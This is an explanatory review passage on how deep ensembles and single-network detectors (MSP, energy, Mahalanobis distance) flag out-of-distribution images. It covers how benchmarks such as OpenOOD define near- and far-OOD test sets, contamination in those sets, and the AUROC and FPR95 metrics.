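# Deep ensembles as detectors of near and far out-of-distribution inputs

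## Deep ensembles and the task of detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one design, train separately on the same data from different random starting weights, and combine their outputs into a single prediction. This prediction is usually more accurate than a single network's. When the ensemble is unsure, a system can decline to act or call in a person. One use of this uncertainty is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the classes the networks learned. Inputs from the learned classes are in-distribution (ID). *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion and then, in a clinic, receives a picture of a different skin condition or of something that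 is not a lesion.

Unfamiliar inputs can resemble the training classes closely (near-OOD) or very little (far-OOD). People often say that deep ensembles detect far-OOD inputs well and near-OOD inputs badly. Whether this is true depends on how detection works and how researchers score it.

### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier passes the pixel values of an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that enters the last layer is the vector of penultimate features, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. From it the last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

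$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases its probability to 0.94.

This calculation has no option for "none of these". A classifier for cats, dogs and horses that receives a picture of a teapot still divides a total probability of one among its three classes, and one of them gets the largest share. The design assumes that every test image comes from the same distribution as the training images, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the closed-world assumption in *OpenOOD*, a widely used benchmark for detectors. When that assumption fails, the output has no correct value, so Xia and Bouganis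 (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat any class prediction on an OOD input as invalid.

A classifier often doesn't spread its probabilities evenly across the classes, even when the input, such as a teapot, belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

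In the same experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. The 91% is misleading when read as a confidence, but it is lower than what most real digits receive, and a detector needs only that difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a simple detection score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it, and describes MSP as a baseline that was not trivial to beat with later methods.

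### The deep ensemble

Two months after that paper, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a different route to better uncertainty. The leading approach at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights in place of a single set of weights. Such networks are harder to implement than ordinary ones and slower to train. The alternative needs almost no new machinery. One starts M copies of a network from different random weights, shows each copy the whole training set in its own random order, and trains the copies independently. At test time one averages their probabilities:

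$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

When two confident members disagree, the ensemble's averaged prediction is uncertain. For example, if one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5.

The original recipe also included a training loss that rewards predicted probabilities for matching the true ones, as the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers already does. In addition, it used adversarial training, in which each network learns from slightly altered copies of the training images as well as the originals. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found adversarial training helpful on some datasets but not strictly necessary.

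Deep ensembles train every member on the full training set. Many ensembles of decision trees instead use bagging, an older method that trains each member on a random resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples. In the deep ensemble experiments, bagging made results worse, and random starting weights and data shuffling produced enough variety without it.

The recommended ensemble size was five networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of wrong answers fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, and then only to 18.7% with ten. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adding networks, up to 50, still helped, but five gave most of the improvement.

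An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five passes for each new image. This complicates comparisons with a single network, since the ensemble's size alone might explain any better performance. To test one version of that explanation, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. They found no improvement in accuracy or calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual hit rates) on moderately or heavily distorted images. Such a network still takes much less computation to train than the ten members they used, so the test does not rule out size as the explanation.

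Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, with five members as the common choice. They add that other researchers have achieved much of the same benefit with less compute, and recommend comparing methods at equal compute where possible. Few benchmarks do this. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, the ensemble classified 80.5% of ordinary test images correctly and the single network 77.1%, and the benchmark lists the ensemble's detection results alongside those of single-network detectors without correcting for the extra training.

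Lakshminarayanan and colleagues already tested their ensembles on classes absent from training. They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. They trained others on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and tested them on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained only on dogs and tested on everything else. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when the classes share it evenly. Entropy on the unseen letters rose as they added members, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. Dropout left a cluster of letters with entropy close to zero, meaning the network labelled them as digits with near certainty.

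The letter experiment offers some evidence about near inputs, since the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. The experiments produced histograms of entropy but no detection rates, so they show that uncertainty rises on new classes but not how many letters a given cut-off would detect.

### A score and a threshold

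Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a decision rule. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the usual one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the 2022 benchmark. A detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and labels x out-of-distribution (OOD) if S(x) is at least some threshold λ, and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. The score can be, for example, one minus the maximum softmax probability, the entropy, or a distance between penultimate features. A deep ensemble therefore becomes a detector only when someone chooses a score to compute from its members, and different scores give different detection results for the same networks.

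The threshold sets the balance between missed unfamiliar inputs and false alarms on familiar ones. It is hard to choose because, as Xia and Bouganis point out, nobody knows before deployment what the OOD inputs will be. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise setting it using ID data, or a separate set of OOD images not used in the final test.

Detecting new classes is a different task from staying accurate when familiar classes look unfamiliar. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which blur, noise or a different camera changes the image but its true label is still a known class, from a wholly different dataset, in which the true label is not among the known classes. Zhang and colleagues write of the first case that "a blurry dog image should be recognized as dog nonetheless". Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet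 and found that ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate of the methods they compared, and the best calibrated once the distortion was strong. That result is often cited in favour of ensembles, but it is not evidence about new classes because the distorted images all belonged to known ones.

The two tasks require opposite behavior from the score. Rising uncertainty is useful in a classifier under covariate shift because it warns the user that accuracy is falling, but in a detector of new classes, high uncertainty on a blurry photo of a dog is a false alarm, since the dog belongs to a known class.

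### AUROC and FPR95

Most studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input.

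Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. There are nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.3 (OOD) and 0.4 (ID), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80 to 90% good, 70 to 80% fair, and anything lower poor or worse.

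When Zhang and colleagues added distorted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution side of their ImageNet test, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD inputs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how wide the range of workable thresholds is. Benchmarks also compute it separately for each OOD dataset, while a deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give an example using ODIN, which scores inputs using a single trained network, in this case one trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 99.1% against Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of other objects) and 89.9% against house numbers, which both look respectable. At a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the house numbers.

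A second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. Lower values are better. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives, and papers differ on this. Yang and colleagues, in the first OpenOOD, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) count ID inputs as positives. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD version 1.5, count OOD inputs as positives.

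| Benchmark | Positives | The threshold must | FPR95 is the share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD (Yang and colleagues) | ID inputs | accept 95% of ID inputs | OOD inputs that pass as familiar |
| OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | OOD inputs | flag 95% of OOD inputs | ID inputs that raise a false alarm |

With only three ID and three OOD images, reaching 95% means getting all three positives right. For the six scores above, both versions of FPR95 happen to be one third. They would differ if the ID score of 0.2 were 0.35 instead. Accepting every ID image would require a threshold above 0.4, which would also accept the OOD image at 0.3, so FPR95 would still be one third. Flagging every OOD image would require lowering the threshold to 0.3, which would also flag the ID images at 0.35 and 0.4, so the same detector on the same images would have an FPR95 of two thirds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues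 warn that values from papers with different conventions are in effect different metrics. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the positives and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 95.2% of clean test images and 57.5% of the most heavily corrupted ones. The ensemble separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 92.4%, the best result among four methods. The other three were a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, and BatchEnsemble, which imitates an ensemble with fewer resources and whose members share most of their weights. The comparison included no detector that measures distances between penultimate features, so it does not show how the ensemble would perform against one.

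A detector's AUROC and its rank among other detectors can also move in opposite directions. On a hard test set, every detector's AUROC may drop while the ensemble still scores highest. On an easy one, the ensemble may reach 95% and still trail another detector at 98%. Evaluating the claim that ensembles do well on far inputs and badly on near ones therefore means checking both how high an ensemble scores on each kind of input and how it ranks there against other detectors.

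## What "near" and "far" mean in the benchmarks

Before testing an ensemble on near and far inputs, researchers have to sort the inputs into those two groups. Some sort images by subject, some by visual appearance, and some by how well existing detectors perform on them. These criteria often but not always agree, and a detector's near-OOD average depends on which datasets it includes.

### How researchers define the two groups

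In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues call a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in its classes (semantic shift). Their far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style (covariate shift). For a classifier of handwritten digits, the near sets are letters and small greyscale pictures of clothes, which have a similar background to the digits. The far sets are photographs and textures. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector built from several classifiers, still uses this definition.

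Zhang and colleagues changed the criterion in version 1.5. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), they group the test sets by content. Near sets show specific objects, such as bottles or apples, as CIFAR does. Far sets show digits, textures or scenes, which differ from CIFAR in meaning and in low-level image statistics.

For ImageNet they use a different rule, because with 1,000 diverse training classes it is hard to say which new classes are close. They labelled datasets near if existing detectors did poorly on them and far if detectors did well. They use "hard-OOD" as another name for near-OOD and "easy-OOD" for far-OOD.

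*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens et al., 2020) measures nearness with the confusion log probability. New classes are near when a classifier is likely to confuse them with the known ones. The score measures the similarity of the two datasets to indicate how hard detection will be. It is continuous, so a benchmark that used it would still need a cut-off between near and far.

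Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define near-OOD images as similar to the training images in appearance but different in meaning. Far-OOD images differ in both. This definition is close to Yang and colleagues', but Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues generate near-OOD images instead of choosing existing datasets. They train a generator to produce images that resemble the training data in the features of a pretrained network and on which the members of an ensemble disagree. They measure this disagreement by mutual information and keep only images whose mutual information is within a fixed range (0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10).

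The generated images contain patches of known objects in an odd order and often show nothing recognisable. They are hard to detect. One network trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 56.4% on them, compared with 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on house numbers. An ensemble's disagreement helped to select the images, so they are not a neutral test of ensemble disagreement. The selecting ensemble mixed several network designs and each tested ensemble used only one, but their disagreements may still be related.

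Other papers define the terms more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes near-OOD inputs as similar "in some way". *FlowCon* (2024) calls CIFAR-10 near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier because the images change in appearance but not in meaning. Yang and colleagues also call this pair near-OOD, but for the opposite reason, that the meaning changes and the appearance does not.

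### The test sets in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues use four sets of training classes. Two of them are ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of it that takes less computation.

| Training classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
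| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Textures contains images of 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The iNaturalist set contains images of plants, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

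Some of these datasets include pictures of the training classes. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes, for tuning detectors. In the first version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, Yang and colleagues removed 2,502 images from Tiny ImageNet, about a quarter of that dataset's test set. For the ImageNet benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning.

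They also left out two older test sets, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN, because the resizing left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

The groups changed between the two versions. On CIFAR, house numbers replaced pictures of clothes in the far group. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues counted Textures, MNIST and house numbers as far, while Zhang and colleagues kept only Textures and added iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Far-OOD averages from the two versions are therefore computed on different datasets.

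Later papers add further variations. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts the ImageNet-O dataset as far-OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) explain in *In or Out?* that the dataset's makers chose images that a standard network had classified with high confidence. The dataset would therefore belong with the near sets by the difficulty rule.

### Where the definitions disagree

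CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A pickup is therefore OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and if the network confidently labels one "truck", the benchmark counts a missed detection, although many users would accept that label. A pickup is near in content, appearance and likelihood of confusion, but whether the label counts as an error depends on how CIFAR-10 defines its truck class. *FlowCon* treats CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as sharing some classes and calls the pair a mixture of near and far.

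Version 1.5 puts Places365 in the far group for CIFAR because its images show scenes rather than single objects. They are still natural photographs, much closer in style to CIFAR's images than handwritten digits are. They can also contain objects from CIFAR's classes, such as cars in a street.

Far inputs aren't always easier to detect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18, a common network, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 77.7% on Places365, a far dataset, but 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on Tiny ImageNet, which are both near datasets.

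The same reversal appears in group averages. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, MSP scored 80.3% on near sets and 77.8% on far ones. The energy score, which combines all the logits, scored 80.9% and 79.8%. A relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, scored higher on far sets (82.9%) than on near ones (80.2%).

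Lee and Kang found the same reversal for MSP across six network designs, with averages of 78.1% near and 75.0% far. They did not remove the overlapping classes from Tiny ImageNet, which probably lowered the near average, so the reversal may be larger than they measured.

With a wide network trained on CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and only 72.3% on MNIST. MSP separated MNIST's handwritten digits from the CIFAR-100 test images less well than it separated CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, even though the digits are far from CIFAR-100 in both content and appearance.

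How hard a dataset is to detect depends on the detector as well as on the images. With the same DenseNet, MSP scored 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.8% on MNIST, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training features scored 74.0% and 91.3%. Lee and Kang chose the number of neighbours for this second detector on the test sets, which favours it slightly but is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

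For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far groups by detector performance. In their ImageNet-1K results, every detector scored higher on the far sets than on the near ones, with MSP averaging 76.0% on near and 85.2% on far. They interpret the large margins as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty for all detectors. But because of how they sorted the datasets, the statement that near inputs are harder is partly true by construction.

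It would be stronger evidence if the order also held for detectors and networks that played no part in the sorting. For averages it often does. Lee and Kang tested Mahalanobis++, a detector from 2025, on 11 ImageNet networks, and it averaged 79.9% on near sets and 92.3% on far ones. Individual datasets are less consistent:

| MSP on two ImageNet networks (AUROC, Lee and Kang) | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) |
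|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 72.1% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.5% | 81.1% | 72.5% |

Textures is the easiest of the three for the older ResNet-50, by a small margin. It is the hardest for the newer ConvNeXt-B, so on this measure it would belong in the near group for that model.

### Known classes in the test sets

A test set for OOD detection should contain none of the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for ImageNet-1K by examining 400 random images from each of the common test sets, ignoring unclear cases. They found objects from the training classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. The highest share, 59.5%, was in a 50-category subset of Places that is often used with ImageNet but is not part of the OpenOOD v1.5 ImageNet benchmark.

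Some of this contamination comes from the class labels. SSB-hard includes rainbow lorikeets as a new class, although ImageNet-1K has a class for lorikeets. Other cases are accidental. A picture in the "striped" category of Textures may show a zebra, and a picture of a table knife may include a plate. Removing overlapping class names doesn't catch these cases, so Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that people must check the images by hand to make a clean and challenging test set.

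A simple calculation shows how much contamination can matter. Suppose that 41.6% of SSB-hard really belongs to the known classes. An ideal detector would rank every genuinely new image above every ImageNet test image, and would rank a mislabelled one above a random test image about half of the time. Its AUROC would be

$$0.584 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 0.5 = 0.792,$$

or about 79%. Some detectors score higher. With a recent network called ConvNeXtV2-B, Lee and Kang measured 87.1% for Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard. If the audit's share holds for their copy of the dataset, the detector must have ranked the mislabelled images above ordinary test images in at least 69% of comparisons. Part of its high score then comes from flagging images that contain known objects.

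Contamination can also penalise a better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, and a vision transformer recognised them with high confidence, which counted as a missed detection. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. Since an ensemble usually recognises known objects better than a single network, contaminated sets may penalise it in the same way.

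Removing the contaminated images greatly improved the detectors' scores and widened some of the differences between them. On the Places subset, the share of OOD images misclassified as in-distribution fell by 19.6 percentage points for MSP and by 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

NINCO, one of the two near sets for ImageNet in version 1.5, is their replacement. They researched each of its 64 classes and checked every image, removing any that showed even part of a known object. They judged borderline cases strictly. Sumatran orangutans don't count as new, because ImageNet has an orangutan class, but northern elephant seals do, because they are not sea lions. They chose the classes to be varied and challenging, so NINCO is not a random sample of the inputs a classifier might receive. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger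 hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The near-OOD average for ImageNet therefore combines NINCO, a clean dataset, with SSB-hard, in which about two in five images may be mislabelled. This contamination makes SSB-hard look harder to detect, and datasets were placed in the near group because they were hard to detect. Contamination can't explain the whole group, because NINCO was also hard. The NINCO results are easier to interpret than the near-OOD average when comparing ensembles with other detectors.

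Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple synthetic images, like those a camera failure might produce. Many detectors did poorly on these images, even though they look nothing like photographs, and some of those detectors had done well on natural images. Much of the ImageNet far group is natural photographs of plants and everyday objects, which don't test this kind of far input.

### Sorting classes by meaning

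Even without such labelling errors, it can be unclear whether a class is new. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier trained on Places365 scenes on ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph labelled "bed" would normally count as OOD, but the classifier could reasonably label it "bedroom". They therefore decided class by class which ImageNet images should count as in-distribution.

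One version uses WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, to measure how closely each ImageNet class is related to the Places365 classes, and counts the closest ones as in-distribution. Depending on the threshold, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes count as in-distribution. In another version, the classes were labelled by hand, and 356 counted as in-distribution.

MSP reached an AUROC of 94.8% when the OOD images were house numbers. When they came from ImageNet, with only the 32 classes that both datasets share removed, it fell to 64.4%. Counting the 140 closest classes as familiar lowered it further, to 62.3%, even though this took the nearest classes out of the OOD set. A likely reason is that the classifier still gave low confidence to many of the images that now counted as familiar.

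The ranking of detectors changed too. OODL, which trains a separate detector on a network's features, had the highest AUROC on house numbers (99.8%) and on the WordNet versions. On the hand-labelled version, using the largest logit as the score gave the highest AUROC, 75.9%. Recalcati and colleagues caution that their hand labels may reward mistakes. For example, the classifier tends to place dogs in a veterinarian's office whatever the background, and such answers are acceptable under some of the labels.

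They also found confusions that similarity of meaning can't predict. The classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, very probably because of their round shape. These classes are distant from bank vaults in WordNet, so a benchmark that sorts classes by meaning would count some easily confused ones as far.

### Detecting a dataset instead of novelty

Using a few fixed test sets can also make a detector seem more general than it is. Researchers tune or partly train some detectors on example OOD images. They usually keep these images separate from the final test images, but both may come from the same dataset. The detector can then do well on the test by learning to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

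Lee and Kang measured how much a detector's AUROC depends on fitting it to images from the same OOD dataset it is tested on. They split each OOD dataset in half, fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. They then repeated the test on the same images with a detector fitted only on the other OOD datasets. The difference between the two AUROCs measures this dependence.

With a linear fit on the features of CIFAR-100 networks, the average AUROC fell from 94.51% to 74.70%. A score not fitted to any OOD data reached 80.84%, so training on the other five datasets gave a worse result than using no OOD data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the linear fit missed 80% of OOD images, up from 26%. On ImageNet the drop in AUROC was smaller, from 98.91% to 91.65%.

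They explain the drop with the geometry of the features. The average features of an OOD dataset t are displaced from those of the training classes by some vector Δ_t. A linear fit on that dataset learns its direction, while a fit on the other datasets learns their average direction. If θ_t is the angle between the two directions, the loss in separation is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \, (1 - \cos\theta_t),$$

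where separation is the distance between the average scores of familiar and OOD images, in standard deviations. The loss is zero when the directions agree, and it grows with the angle and with the length of the displacement. The formula assumes that the features of both groups are spread in the same way. Even so, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured losses on ImageNet.

The directions differ largely because each dataset lies close to different training classes. Lee and Kang tested this with a fit that used the distances from an image to the centres of the 100 classes, always in the same class order. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell by 16.8 points when they held out the dataset. It fell by only 6.8 points when they sorted the distances by size, which removed the information about which class was closest.

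Datasets with the same "near" or "far" label can differ in how well a given model detects them. Handwritten digits and textures are both far from CIFAR-100, but a trained model that separates one of them well from CIFAR-100 may separate the other poorly.

Choosing a single constant caused no such loss. When Lee and Kang tuned one constant on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for tuning, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 80.74%, compared with 80.73% when they tuned it on the other test datasets. The designated dataset for CIFAR-100 is Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the six test sets, so only five of the six are new datasets.

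The entropy of a deep ensemble involves no fitting on OOD images, so its benchmark results can't be inflated in this way. Lee and Kang's result suggests that a rival method with one tuned constant gains little unfair advantage over the ensemble. But a rival that fits many weights to the benchmark's own OOD datasets could score much better than an ensemble on the benchmark and still do worse on a new dataset.

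## The single-network detectors that ensembles are compared with

Most of the single-network detectors compared with deep ensembles are post-hoc, meaning they compute an OOD score from one already trained classifier. Lee and Kang group them by what they need to score an image. Some need only the logits, others also need the features of the training images, and a few depend on a constant that has to be chosen.

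Whether a detector uses a network's features or only its logits affects which inputs it can detect. The logit of class k is z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the penultimate feature vector, w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, h can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. If an image is unusual only in those directions, only a detector that uses the features can find it. An ensemble's entropy is also computed from logits, though from those of several networks.

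### Scores from the logits

The maximum-logit detector skips the softmax that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on, and uses −max z_k as its OOD score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy, which combines all K logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature T is a constant, usually 1, and a high energy marks an input as OOD. Three sets of logits for a three-class network show how the scores differ:

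| Logits | Top probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2 | −2.41 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 7 | −7.41 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 2 | −3.10 |

The second row adds 5 to every logit of the first. This multiplies every exponential by e⁵, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities and their entropy stay the same. The energy falls by 5. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant diseases, gives the same reason for preferring energy to MSP: energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which the softmax removes.

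The two scores are linked by a simple identity (at T = 1):

$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number nearly the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

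"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training gives familiar images low energy. For each training image, the loss pushes the logit of the correct class up and the other logits down by the same total amount. Once the correct class has the largest logit, its increase outweighs the other changes and the energy falls. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss. Energy depends on this constant and MSP doesn't, so training doesn't directly control the extra information in energy. Low energy on familiar images is a side effect of training, and it may be stronger in some networks than in others.

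Results for the energy score were also mixed. Across six OOD datasets, mostly of scenes, textures and digits, it reduced the average share of OOD images misclassified as in-distribution from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

Energy should work best on far inputs that produce weak evidence for every class, because all their logits are small. A near input often produces strong evidence for one wrong class. For example, a dog classifier may give a wolf a large "husky" logit. The wolf's energy is then low and its top probability high, so energy and MSP both miss it. MSP and entropy have an advantage over energy when a new class resembles several known ones equally. In the third row of the table, three equal logits give the highest entropy of the three rows, but their energy is lower than the first row's, which makes the input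 look more familiar.

Several other detectors also use the softmax. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. ODIN does this too, and shifts the pixels slightly to raise the top probability, which is expected to rise more for familiar images. KL matching compares the predicted probabilities with typical ones. None of these methods recovers the overall level of the logits, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all of them, whatever the temperature.

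### The Mahalanobis distance

Distance-based detectors compare h with the features of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The basic version has three steps:

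1. Average the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training feature vector the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean and take the smallest.

$$S(x) = \min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis detector models each class's features as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such Gaussians would produce class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer's. But other feature distributions can also produce probabilities of that form, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. To check the assumption, they classified test images by the nearest class mean and found this about as accurate as the softmax.

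Suppose that h has only two features and that there are two equally common classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (6, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, and the two features are uncorrelated. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from A's mean in a straight line. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

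The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common for members of class A. The second is four standard deviations away, in a direction where the training images hardly vary. Both points are farther from B than from A.

This sensitivity to rare directions should help with far inputs, which can differ from the training images in many directions at once. Near inputs are harder because the distance adds up contributions from every direction, including many that don't distinguish the new class from the old ones. With 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, the squared distances of familiar images average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A new class that lies three standard deviations from the nearest known class, but in only one direction, raises the average by 9. The resulting AUROC is about 58%, compared with about 97% from measuring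 that one direction alone.

### The relative distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied the Mahalanobis distance in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions of feature space. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means than the CIFAR-100 images. The two groups looked similar in the remaining directions, which made up a large part of the total distance and so obscured the difference.

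Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured to a single Gaussian that they fit to all the training features without using the class labels:

$$S(x) = \min_c \, \mathrm{MD}_c(h) - \mathrm{MD}_0(h)$$

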